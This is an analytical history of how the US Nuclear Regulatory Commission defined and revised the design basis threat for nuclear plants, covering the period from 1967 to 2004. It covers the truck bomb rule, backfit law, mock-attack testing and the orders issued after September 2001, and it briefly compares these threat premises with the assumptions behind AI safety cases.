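# Design Basis Threat Revisions in Nuclear Security and What They Offer for Updating AI Threat Assumptions

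## What a design basis threat is and how a site is judged against it

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers, both insiders and outsiders, that a nuclear site's protection must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, writes the DBT. Other countries have their own, and many follow guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The company licensed to run a site, called the licensee, must protect it and plans its guards, fences, sensors and procedures around the DBT.

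A plant can therefore pass a security evaluation one year and fail it the next without reducing its security, because the regulator has changed the attacker it must defend against. US law requires "adequate protection" of every plant, a level of safety and security that the licensee must reach regardless of cost, and the DBT largely determines that level. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that set the present public wording, describes the revision as redefining the security that a plant needs for adequate protection.

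A regulator can also prescribe the security measures themselves, such as the number and type of barriers, and a site that has them complies until the list is rewritten. The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, calls this the prescriptive approach. Under the performance-based approach, the regulator gives the operator a DBT and judges whether the operator's design can defeat it. The IAEA recommends a DBT where a successful attack would have severe consequences, because it gives more assurance that the protection is sufficient, though both regulator and operator then need more skill and money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule proposed in June 2026, describes US rules as a mix of the two approaches. Under the performance-based part, an unchanged plant can fall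 short when the DBT is revised.

### From intelligence to a mock attack

A DBT is based on a threat assessment, a judgment about which attackers exist and what they can do, drawn from intelligence and past attacks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Threat Assessment*, agency staff track terrorist tactics with the FBI and other agencies and send the commissioners a review of the threat environment every twelve months. If something calls the current DBT into question, they notify the commissioners at once. The staff look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies comment on the staff's proposals.

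The NRC draws the DBT from this assessment, describing attackers in general terms and leaving the defence to the licensee. Each licensee sets out a strategy for its own site in a security plan, a contingency plan for responding to an attack, and a training and qualification plan for its guards. The NRC reviews and approves all of these plans, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. For companies that want to build new reactors, *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) begins at an earlier stage, with the layout of the buildings, then covers the protection system and an analysis of its effectiveness against the DBT. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, a short introduction for the public, describes much the same sequence for countries in general.

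A site is then tested against the DBT, partly on paper and on computers and partly through a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack that shows whether the site's guards can defeat the DBT. The NRC has run such exercises at power plants since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026); under an April 2026 decision, it will phase out the exercises it leads by 2028 and observe ones led by licensees.

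Revising the design basis threat affects every later step that depends on it. The approved plan still describes the site correctly, and the guards' win in last year's exercise still stands, but both are evidence about defending the site against the old threat rather than the revised one.

### Sabotage, theft and the insider

The NRC has two DBTs. The first covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a nuclear facility that could endanger the public through radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) deals with this threat. The first DBT applies to power reactors and to the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive nuclear material. The second covers the theft or diversion of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon, and applies only to those fuel plants.

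The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes the two design basis threats in almost identical public wording. The outside attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know enough about the plant to find its critical equipment. They may come as one group through one entry point or as several groups and individuals through many. They have automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. A vehicle bomb may accompany the assault by land or water. A cyber attack is listed separately.

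A saboteur only has to get in, but a thief also has to get out with the material. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), teaching material from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, therefore traces sabotage routes one way and theft routes both ways. If a site has 20 ways in and the same number out, there are 400 combinations for a thief. A more cautious defender can ignore the exit and aim to stop thieves before they move the material.

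Both DBTs include insiders in two roles. An insider may help outside attackers, either actively, for example by disabling an alarm or joining the violence, or passively, by passing on information. The DBTs also include a separate "internal threat", a person who acts from within. The IAEA defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help someone else commit one. Insiders are hard to defend against because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass some of the protection. Sandia's instructors therefore teach two analyses, one of outsiders with inside help and one of insiders alone. In 2007 they still did the second by hand on worksheets.

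Who counts as an insider depends partly on jurisdiction. One commenter on the 2007 rule wanted the NRC to treat police, other first responders and National Guard troops as possible insiders. The agency declined because these responders do not belong to the licensee's workforce and have no unescorted access to the protected area. An infiltrator among them therefore counts as an external attacker who uses deception.

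The public text does not give the number of attackers, a bomb size or a full list of weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps these details, called the adversary characteristics, in documents open only to people with clearance and a need to know. The NRC treats the documents as guidance and may update them after a threat review without amending the regulation, provided the change stays within the scope of the public wording. That wording is broad. For example, it refers to "suitable weapons", "including" automatic ones. A plant that has not changed can therefore fail because it is judged against a harder attacker, and an outsider who compares this year's regulation with last year's will find no difference.

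### A chosen line, and what lies above it

The NRC bases its DBT on the largest adversary against which "private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend", rather than on the most likely attack or the worst one imaginable. It rejected the worst-case standard in 2007, arguing that people can go on inventing attack scenarios without limit.

This standard depends on the guards as well as the attackers. US law reserves the most powerful weapons for the military and the police, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to set a DBT that only such weapons could defeat. So a real attacker may still fall outside the DBT. The DBT can also change while the threat stays the same. The NRC noted that a larger DBT may become reasonable if private guards obtain better means of response.

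Several commenters suspected that "reasonably" meant "affordably", although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not legally consider cost when it decides what adequate protection is. The NRC denied this. It said that it based the DBT on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on private guards, and that cost could enter only later, in the choice between ways of meeting the requirement. The IAEA is more open about considering cost. Under its guide, governments adjust the attacker's assumed capabilities for policy reasons after the intelligence work is finished. Caution about gaps in the intelligence, or concern for public confidence, will tend to raise those capabilities, and a comparison of costs with benefits may lower them. American law nominally rules out lowering them because of cost, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether the NRC avoids doing so in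 practice, because the figures that would show it are secret.

The IAEA advises officials against leaving an attacker out of the DBT on the grounds that existing defences would stop that attacker. If they did, an operator could later remove those defences as unnecessary, and nothing in the DBT would require keeping them.

For attackers who exceed the DBT, the IAEA gives the state the main responsibility and the operator a supporting role. The NRC agrees that a licensee need not develop a strategy against such a force (an older rule separately excludes attacks by enemy states). But it refused to define where the company's duty ends and the government's begins, calling a fixed boundary neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards who meet a larger force to keep fighting with declining effectiveness, while local, state and federal authorities respond with whatever resources they have.

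Both sides were uneasy with this in their 2007 comments. The industry stressed that threats beyond the DBT are a matter for national defence. But some critics argued that if private guards cannot reasonably be expected to stop an attack, the government should take over the guarding. The NRC answered that it had no authority to do that, and that two chains of command inside one plant could make the reactor less safe. The second point is a fair argument against stationing soldiers inside a plant, but it doesn't address the critics' main worry, which is how quickly outside help would arrive.

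### The arithmetic of a failed plant

The textbook measure of a protection system is a product of two probabilities:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers in time to make them stop and fight before they finish. Sandia's instructors use the term "critical detection point" for the last sensor on a route at which the guards need less time to respond than the attackers need to finish. If the attackers are first detected after that point, the guards will arrive too late. P(interruption) is therefore the cumulative chance of detection up to and including that sensor.

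Neutralisation means that the guards defeat the attackers, who surrender, flee, are captured or die. P(neutralisation) is the probability of this given that interruption has happened.

An example with invented figures, including a required level of 0.8, shows how the product can fall when the site stays the same. The attackers must pass a fence, an outer door and an inner door, whose sensors detect them with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The guards need 5 minutes to respond. Under the old DBT, the attackers still have 6 minutes of work left when they reach the inner door, so detection by any of the three sensors gives the guards enough time. If the sensors work independently, the chance that all of them miss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so P(interruption) is 0.9. Once the guards interrupt the attackers, they win nine fights in ten.

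Now the regulator revises the DBT to assume more attackers, with better weapons and with tools that cut the time for each task by a quarter. They need only 4.5 minutes from the inner door, and the guards need 5 minutes to respond. The inner sensor still works as well as before, but its alarm now comes too late, so the critical detection point moves out to the outer door. The chance that both remaining sensors miss the attackers is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The same guards now win six in ten fights against the larger force.

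| Invented figures | Old threat | New threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers' remaining time at the inner door | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Guards' response time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| P(interruption) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| P(neutralisation) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| P(effective) | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Required level | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Adding guards would barely be enough, because with P(interruption) at 0.8, the site would reach the required 0.8 only if the guards won every fight. If the licensee instead strengthens the barrier behind the inner door to delay the attackers by another minute, the inner sensor counts again and P(interruption) returns to 0.9. The guards would then have to win about 89% of fights.

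This calculation covers one route. The rating of the whole site is the lowest figure for any route, because the site is only as secure as its weakest route. A revision can also lower the rating by adding routes, as when the 2007 rule gave the attackers boats. Adding a route may leave the rating unchanged, but it cannot raise it.

Real evaluations are more complicated than the formula. Analysts write a detailed scenario and judge the outcome with simulations and force-on-force exercises, relying on expert opinion at every stage. Sandia's instructors taught a shortcut, in which the analyst takes P(interruption) from a model of the route, estimates P(neutralisation) from the numbers, weapons and arrival times of the two sides, and multiplies the two. Their own slides called this method "now-discredited", but they kept it because a short course has no time for a better one. A route model includes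 the barriers that attackers cross but little about what each attacker is doing at each moment, and the outcome of a gunfight depends on those actions. The example therefore shows why an unchanged site can fail, but it can't be used to estimate the score of any actual plant.

There is no public numerical pass mark, such as 0.8. The current regulation requires a licensee to provide "high assurance". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 to replace that phrase with "reasonable assurance", because its commissioners decided in 2016 that the two were functionally equivalent.

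### Safety cases and the threat premise

In several industries, engineers set out this kind of reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If people might attack or misuse the system, the argument needs a threat premise about who those people are and what they can do. At a nuclear plant, the DBT is that premise. An AI developer relies on the same kind of premise when arguing that a model is safe to release because its safeguards stop the people likely to abuse it. If a technique for getting around safeguards, once known only to a few specialists, becomes available to anyone, the old test results for the same model are still accurate, but the developer ran those tests against weaker opponents than the model now faces. Nuclear regulators have put licensees in this position more than once while their plants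 were already running, and the licensees had a legal duty to catch up.

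## The first assumed attacker and the truck bomb amendment, 1967 to 2001

American regulators decided which attackers nuclear plant operators could ignore about ten years before they described the ones operators had to defend against. In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing, arguing that Cuba might bomb the reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in the 1970s, told the hearing board not to consider the issue. In September 1967 it made that position a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13.

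Under this regulation, a company does not have to design a plant against attack or sabotage "by an enemy of the United States". The commission argued that nobody could predict how an enemy would attack, and that a civilian company could not build defences against every modern weapon. It said that protection from foreign enemies was the military's job and that all citizens shared the burden of it. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the commission did not want to discuss the rest at public hearings.

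Siegel took the commission to court. He argued that the probability of an attack in 1967 did not matter, because the reactors would run from 1970 to 2011 and the threat could change in that time. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The judges held that Congress expected an applicant to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. They accepted the commission's view that such a burden would stifle civilian nuclear power. The court left the future threat from foreign enemies to the government and did not find that the threat was small.

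The 1967 regulation excludes attackers based on who they are, regardless of their weapons. That works well enough for a missile from Cuba but is harder to apply to a few people with a truck. The nuclear industry later used the regulation to argue against planning for truck bombs.

### Three attackers and one insider

In the late 1970s, the NRC described the attackers that plants did have to defeat. It adopted the version for power plants in early 1977, according to a 2004 *Petition for Rulemaking* from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California campaign group. The rules for fuel plants and for shipments of weapons-usable material took longer, and the NRC put them out for public comment in July 1977 and again in August 1978. From 1979, 10 CFR 73.1 described both the sabotage threat and the theft threat.

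For sabotage, the 1979 text required protection against "several persons" making a "determined violent external assault" or attacking by stealth or deception. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) repeats that wording. The attackers' weapons could range "up to and including" hand-held automatic ones. The NRC removed that limit in 2007 by shortening the phrase to "including". The attackers could also use incapacitating agents, but the text gave them no vehicles, so in effect they came on foot. The internal threat was a single "insider", who might be an employee in any position.

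"Several" meant three outside attackers. The number became public through the licensing of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where the state's governor argued that a likely attacking group could have up to twelve members. The NRC's staff and the plant's owner replied that the rules did not allow anyone to require protection against more than three outsiders and one insider, and the agency's appeal board agreed. The board published its decision with some passages removed, but the Committee to Bridge the Gap recounts that the NRC then released the underlying documents, which included the number, in response to freedom of information requests. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes the insider as "passive", someone who could supply information about the plant but would not join the assault.

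No terrorists had ever attacked an American nuclear plant, so the NRC worked from attacks on other kinds of target. The small number of assumed attackers also reflected the conventional wisdom of the 1970s, which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, was that the police and intelligence services would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The Committee to Bridge the Gap adds that the NRC expected to be warned of a threat to any particular plant early enough for the licensee to take extra measures. The DBT therefore depended on agencies that neither the NRC nor the licensees controlled. If those agencies missed a larger plot, the plant would face more attackers than it was required to defend against.

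### The backfit rule

Anyone who wanted the NRC to assume a more capable attacker had to deal with the backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109, *Backfitting*). A backfit is a new requirement imposed on a facility that is already licensed. The rule protects licensees from frequent changes in requirements, and it requires the NRC to settle a series of questions in order.

1. Is the change a backfit? It is if a new regulation, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, makes a licensee alter its equipment, design, procedures or organisation.
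2. Does an exception apply? The NRC may skip the remaining tests if the change brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements, if adequate protection depends on it, or if the agency is "defining or redefining" what level of protection is adequate. It must document its reasons, though in an emergency it may do so afterwards.
3. If no exception applies, would the change bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection? A marginal improvement fails this test even if it is cheap.
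4. Does that increase justify the direct and indirect costs? The analysis can cover nine listed factors, including the change in risk to the public, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and the burden on the NRC itself.

A lawsuit gave the exception for adequate protection its present form. The first backfit rule, from 1970, contained the substantial-increase test but no cost test. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, criticized the rule for not making the agency systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the chairman of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have made plants less safe. The NRC added the cost test that year.

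The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when it ordered a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but still struck down the rule. The court held that one section of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and that the agency may not consider cost in setting or enforcing that level, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Another section allows the NRC to demand more than adequate protection but doesn't oblige it to, and in those cases the agency may consider cost and even apply a strict cost-benefit test. The court added that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

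The 1985 rule failed over a narrower point. The NRC accepted that it could not use cost to excuse a plant from the existing standard of adequate protection, but it told the court that it would consider cost before raising that standard. The judges held that this brought cost into "the very core" of adequate protection, and they suspected that the NRC had made the rule vague on purpose. In 1988 the agency issued a new version that excluded cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection, in the words of NRC guidelines. The same court upheld this version the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

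This matters for a DBT because a revision can take either path. If the NRC finds that a new kind of attacker has changed what counts as adequate protection, every plant must comply, whatever the cost. If it finds that plants are already adequately protected and that the change would make them safer still, it must show that the improvement is worth the money. The NRC decides which finding to make, and the evidence about the attacker may be the same in both cases. Unlike the 2007 rule, the first real revision, in 1994, did not redefine adequate protection.

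### Why the NRC declined to add truck bombs

Several times before 1993, the NRC considered vehicle attacks and decided not to plan for them. Its rule *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), which has the same title as the guide, describes these decisions. In the mid-1970s, a draft of the first security requirements included barriers to keep ground vehicles away from vital areas, the parts of a plant that contain its essential equipment, but the commissioners left the barriers out.

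The question came up again in the 1980s, after truck bombings in the Middle East. In May 1985 Daniel Hirsch, the president of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, and two colleagues asked a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent expert panel, to support protection against truck bombs and a larger assumed force. According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, the subcommittee's members declined. Some argued that a plant protected against these attacks would still be vulnerable to others, which the NRC would then have to address too. One member knew of no case in which terrorists had set out to kill thousands of uninvolved people.

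In 1986 the NRC accepted that chain-link fences would not stop a vehicle. But it reasoned that guards with shoulder-fired weapons would respond promptly and limit what the intruders could do, so barriers might not substantially increase protection. The IAEA now advises against leaving an attacker out of the DBT for this kind of reason.

Two years later, after consulting the National Security Council and other agencies, the NRC again left the DBT unchanged. This time it told licensees to prepare contingency plans in case a truck bomb threat arose. Such plans are much cheaper than permanent barriers, but they help only if someone detects the threat before an attack.

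In January 1991, the Committee to Bridge the Gap and its ally, the Nuclear Control Institute, formally petitioned the NRC to add vehicle bombs to the design basis threat, raise the number of attackers from three to 20, and assume that the attackers could work in coordinated teams. The NRC refused in June. It said there had been only one truck bomb attack in the United States, in 1970, and no other vehicle bombing in the Western Hemisphere, none outside areas of civil unrest, and none against a nuclear activity.

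The statement about the Western Hemisphere was wrong, since truck bombs had hit a newspaper and the security service's headquarters in Bogotá in 1989. Past attacks were still a reasonable place to start, but a single new attack can overturn an argument based on them, and a barrier takes months to design and build. The NRC expected the people who wanted a change to prove it was needed, and probably only an attack would have convinced it.

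### February 1993

On 7 February 1993 an intruder drove a station wagon through the gate at Three Mile Island and crashed into the turbine building. Twelve days later the two groups asked the NRC to reopen their petition. On 26 February terrorists detonated a van bomb at the World Trade Center. The NRC agreed in early March to reconsider, and split the work into two phases, the first on vehicles and the second on the number and abilities of the attackers.

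After Three Mile Island, the NRC re-examined how well plants could handle a violent assault by attackers arriving in a vehicle, and concluded that a vehicle could give them advantages it had not considered before. This invalidated the 1986 argument about guards. The World Trade Center bombing invalidated most of the 1991 argument, because a group inside the United States had organised a major vehicle bombing and built the bomb undetected, using materials bought on the open market. The NRC now thought a vehicle bomb "somewhat more likely to develop without advance indications" than it had believed, which also weakened the case for relying on contingency plans.

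Yet the NRC's staff found no sign of an actual vehicle threat to the nuclear industry and still rated the overall threat as low. The agency said it wanted to keep a prudent margin between the current threat estimate and the more capable attacker assumed in the DBT. A threat assessment can thus justify a revision even when it rates the danger as low, if it shows that a capability is easier to acquire or hide than people had thought.

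### What the 1994 rule required

The August 1994 rule added two threats to the DBT for power plants: a four-wheel-drive vehicle that could carry attackers and their equipment close to vital areas, and a four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb. After the industry complained, the NRC clarified that these were separate threats and that a plant did not have to defeat both at once. To define the bomb, the agency had examined several hundred vehicle bombings worldwide from roughly the previous decade. It gave licensees the details as safeguards information, the category of unclassified security information that US law bars from public release.

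Every plant had to install barriers against vehicle intrusion. The licensee then had to check whether those barriers also met the NRC's goals for protection against the bomb. If they fell short, the licensee could add protection, or propose a cheaper alternative if it could show that full protection was not worth the extra cost. The alternative still had to give "substantial protection". Licensees had until the end of February 1995 to describe their plans and until the end of February 1996 to carry them out. The NRC first proposed about a year for construction, then extended this to 18 months after licensees raised problems with supplies, weather and planned shutdowns.

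Barriers against intrusion also provided much of the protection against bombs. According to an NRC staff paper, the commissioners chose this approach in June 1993, aiming mainly to stop intrusion and treating some protection against bombs as a further benefit. The NRC estimated that at 80 to 90 percent of sites, a barrier near the existing boundary would also keep a bomb at a safe distance. Those sites would pay between $290,000 and $2.96 million each, depending on their size and the vehicle. The others would pay up to $3.66 million. Even if all of the roughly 67 sites had paid the highest figure, the total would have been about $245 million.

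### A cost test without a probability

The NRC found no sign of an actual vehicle threat to the industry, so it concluded that neither event in 1993 required it to redefine adequate protection. Under the backfit rule, it therefore had to show that the amendment would substantially increase protection at a justified cost.

The industry objected more to the NRC's case for barriers than to the barriers themselves. Its main representative, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, agreed that plants should deter vehicle intrusions and be able to shut down safely after an explosion outside the boundary. It called these measures prudent for protecting employees, investment and public confidence, but considered the details of the rule too conservative. The Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group, which represented 15 utilities, criticized the analysis, arguing in effect that the NRC could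 not claim a substantial increase in safety without any figure for the risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had similar doubts and also thought the NRC was moving too fast, though four of its members called the rule prudent and effective.

The NRC replied that nobody could supply such a figure. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because they have data on many similar valves, but terrorist attacks provide no such data. An expert review in 1978 had concluded that the probability of sabotage "cannot be estimated with any confidence", and national intelligence estimates also avoided putting numbers on nuclear terrorism. The agency instead asked what would happen if someone placed the assumed bomb at the most damaging spots inside the protected area of an existing plant. It found that the contribution to the risk of core damage "could be high".

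This answer is only half of a cost-benefit analysis. The value of a barrier depends on how much harm a bomb would do and how likely an attack is, and the NRC had studied only the harm. For the likelihood, it relied on a policy judgment already built into its rules, that a violent assault was likely enough to warrant protection. It then asked whether a vehicle would help the attackers already assumed in the DBT. The NRC was right that an invented probability would have been misleading. But its finding that the cost was justified was still a judgment, which was easier to accept because the barriers were fairly cheap. The same method would have given much less guidance on a measure that cost a hundred times as much.

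Several utilities also invoked the 1967 regulation, arguing that a truck bomb would be an attack by an enemy of the United States, so defending against it was the government's job. The NRC answered that the regulation arose from a dispute about missiles, and that a company can build a vehicle barrier but not a missile defence. The vehicle, explosives and knowledge were all available inside the country, so an attacker would not need a foreign sponsor. The argument about practicality is stronger, and it changed the test from who the attacker is to what a licensee can reasonably do.

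The rule's legal basis also affected what plants had to build. One commenter objected to the cheaper alternatives, arguing that cost should not be considered in deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC replied that the rule went beyond adequate protection, so the agency could consider cost. If the NRC had instead redefined adequate protection, it could not have excused a plant from the full standard because of the expense.

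### The phase that did not follow

The second phase was to cover the number and abilities of the attackers. NRC staff sent the commissioners a classified paper on it in March 1994, but according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, it led to no change in the regulation over the next ten years. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, reportedly with a larger bomb than the one in New York, raised the question of whether the new rule was already out of date. The committee warned the NRC against "fighting the last war". The NRC went ahead with the rule and promised to re-evaluate the vehicle measures in light of the attack.

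The NRC was easing other requirements. In December 1997 its *Changes to Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements* deleted some measures against insiders that the agency considered marginal, redundant or no longer effective.

The NRC also continued to rely on warnings. In December 1999, amid widespread fear of attacks during the millennium celebrations, it advised licensees that they did not need to increase security. There was a plot that month against Los Angeles airport, and the Committee to Bridge the Gap points out that a customs inspection at the Canadian border uncovered it by chance, without advance intelligence. One case cannot show how often warnings fail, but the small DBT made no allowance for this kind of failure.

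### Mock attacks at 57 plants

During the 1990s the NRC ran a programme of force-on-force exercises, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, to test whether guards could defeat the attackers described in the existing DBT. It was the only programme that tested this directly, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* by Edwin Lyman (2026), director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC provided the mock attackers, used intelligence information to choose the scenarios and hired contractors with special forces experience. The attackers tried to simulate destroying a target set, the combination of equipment and operator actions that they must defeat to cause a serious release.

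By 1998 the NRC had tested guards with mock attacks at 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of the 57 (47 percent) the guards failed to stop the attackers. Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003) point out in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* that plants typically knew the date six months ahead. The Committee to Bridge the Gap adds that plants enlarged their guard forces for the tests and faced only three mock attackers.

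The defenders would probably have done worse without the notice and the extra guards, which makes the failures more serious and a pass weaker evidence of good security. The figures combine results from several years, however, so they do not show how many plants would have failed at any one time.

In nearly half of these tests, the guards could not protect the plant even though they knew the date in advance. The results undermined the assumption that a plant with an approved security plan could defeat the DBT. They also cast doubt on the NRC's 1986 argument that plants did not have to install vehicle barriers because their guards would respond in time. The results could not settle whether three was the right number of attackers, because they did not show how many attackers, if any, a plant would face.

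Lyman writes that the results embarrassed the industry, and that instead of fixing the problems, it pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC closed it in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent in August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision. In November the press reported the closure and the failure rate, and the NRC restored the programme after the public and elected officials protested.

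The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik objected again and called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Most of this story comes from Lyman and the Committee to Bridge the Gap, who had campaigned for stricter security for years, which is a reason for some caution about their account of the industry's motives. But the proposal had a clear conflict of interest even without their account, because a company that chooses the scenario and supplies the attackers can make its own test easier, and it loses money if it fails.

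Lyman reports that the NRC was nevertheless on course to adopt the proposal in September 2001. The assumed attackers still numbered three.

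## How the NRC enlarged the assumed attacker after September 11, 2001 to 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC took nineteen months to decide on a larger assumed attacking force, and licensees then had eighteen months to prepare for it. Because the plants kept running throughout, the NRC had to give licensees instructions before it had decided which attackers they had to be able to stop.

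### From advice to orders

The NRC first responded to the September 11 attacks by issuing advisories. It immediately told plants to go to the highest security level in the system then in use, and on 6 October 2001 it recommended that they add guards and take care with temporary workers. Wells (2004), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted more than 60 such advisories by the end of March 2003. Jim Wells, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gave this account in testimony to a House subcommittee.

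NRC inspectors checked the plants between October 2001 and January 2002 and concluded that all of them had followed the advice, but that licensees had interpreted it differently. The NRC then made much of the advice binding through an order, an instruction to named licensees that needs no public comment. More orders followed, and the NRC (2009) listed the main ones in the introduction to a security rule.

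| Date | NRC action | What it meant for licensees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 11 September 2001 | Advisories | Recommended measures, not binding |
| 25 February 2002 | Interim measures order | Carry out a secret list of measures by 31 August 2002 |
| 7 January 2003 | Access order | Stop using temporary clearances; finish background checks before giving anyone unescorted access |
| 29 April 2003 | DBT order | Submit new security plans by 29 April 2004 and carry them out by 29 October 2004 |
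| 29 April 2003 | Training order | Train and test armed guards more often and under more varied conditions |
| 29 April 2003 | Work-hours order | Limit guards to 16 hours' work in 24, 26 in 48 and 72 in a week |
| 29 October 2004 | Approval of all revised plans | Defend the site under the new plan |

The access order dealt with an old problem. Plants take on hundreds of temporary workers, mostly when they shut down to refuel, and the NRC had found that some people with temporary clearances had not reported their criminal records.

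The NRC's February 2002 *Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)* explained why advice was no longer enough. The agency considered the plants' response to the advisories adequate, but the high threat had "persisted longer than expected", and it wanted the measures to have a firm place in its regulatory framework. Once an order imposes a measure, a licensee that is short of money can no longer drop it without the regulator's permission.

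Orders were also faster than rulemaking. The truck bomb rule had taken about seventeen months from the NRC's decision to reconsider the matter to the final text, while the February order took effect on the day the NRC issued it. A licensee had 20 days to ask for a hearing, where it could argue that the NRC had acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", but asking for one did not suspend the order. The NRC could also put the sensitive part of an order in an attachment of safeguards information, as it did with the interim measures and the new DBT.

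The NRC had not yet decided which new attackers to assume, so it could not ask licensees to show that they would defeat them. The February order instead prescribed specific security measures. The list is secret, but Wells describes the advisories and orders as adding barriers, guards and patrols and restricting access. Some measures could be unnecessary or even unsafe at a particular site, so licensees had 20 days to tell the NRC which ones they could not or need not adopt.

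The interim measures had no end date. When the NRC issued the new DBT in April 2003, it kept them in force and said it would consider relaxing them only after it had approved a plant's new plans and the licensee had fully carried them out. This prevented licensees from dropping the interim measures before the new ones were in place.

### Adequate protection without a cost test

In both orders, the NRC found that the new requirements would give it reasonable assurance that the public would "continue to be adequately protected". That finding matched the backfit rule's exception for adequate protection, so the NRC did not have to justify the requirements' cost, although neither order mentions the rule or cost.

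The truck bomb rule had let licensees propose cheaper alternatives. The NRC's *Issuance of Order Requiring Compliance with Revised Design Basis Threat* (2003), however, let them propose measures different from those in the regulations only if these protected the plant equally well against the new DBT.

The order also superseded the DBT in the published regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, for every operating power reactor. Until the NRC rewrote it in 2007, the regulation still described an attacker that the agency no longer used to judge these plants.

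The NRC issued the 2003 revision by order, which let it skip public comment, but plants did not have to meet the new requirements any sooner after the attacks than they had after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The deadline for finishing vehicle barriers came about three years after the bombing, and the deadline for carrying out the new plans came about three years and seven weeks after September 2001. The wait was partly due to the 2003 revision being much larger. But most of the time was spent choosing the threat and preparing the sites, and skipping public comment shortens neither. The more useful difference after 2001 was that plants had binding interim measures for most of the wait.

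### How the staff chose the attackers

Most of what the public knows about the choice comes from GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO auditors compared the secret drafts, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who took part.

The NRC's threat staff used a screening method that they had begun developing in 1999. They went through intelligence reports and discarded any weapon or tactic that the DBT already covered, or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each one that remained, they considered:

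- who had used it, and whether that group operated in the United States or only abroad;
- whether the attack took place in a stable country or in a civil war, since terrorists in the United States would find it harder to supply themselves and stay hidden;
- how often terrorists had used it, and how easily they could buy it on the open or black market;
- what they had used it against, since a theatre, like the one Chechen rebels seized in Moscow in October 2002, has far less security than a reactor.

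The staff consulted intelligence agencies when they needed more information and then decided whether to recommend the item. The method made their judgments more consistent, but it contained no formula, so someone still had to judge how much a bombing in Saudi Arabia mattered to a U.S. power plant.

The NRC had very little intelligence about attacks on nuclear plants, so the staff based the assumed number of attackers on the size of the groups behind terrorist attacks worldwide. The new number is secret, but it falls within the range of most known terrorist cells. The staff rejected a larger number because they reasoned that the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it struck, and that several teams like those of September 11 would not necessarily all attack one plant.

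The point about detection is a milder form of the 1970s belief that had kept the assumed number of attackers at three. The commissioners now accepted that a plant might get no specific warning of an attack, which is compatible with the point about detection because a small group may escape notice where a large one would not. But the assumed number of attackers still depended partly on the police and intelligence services.

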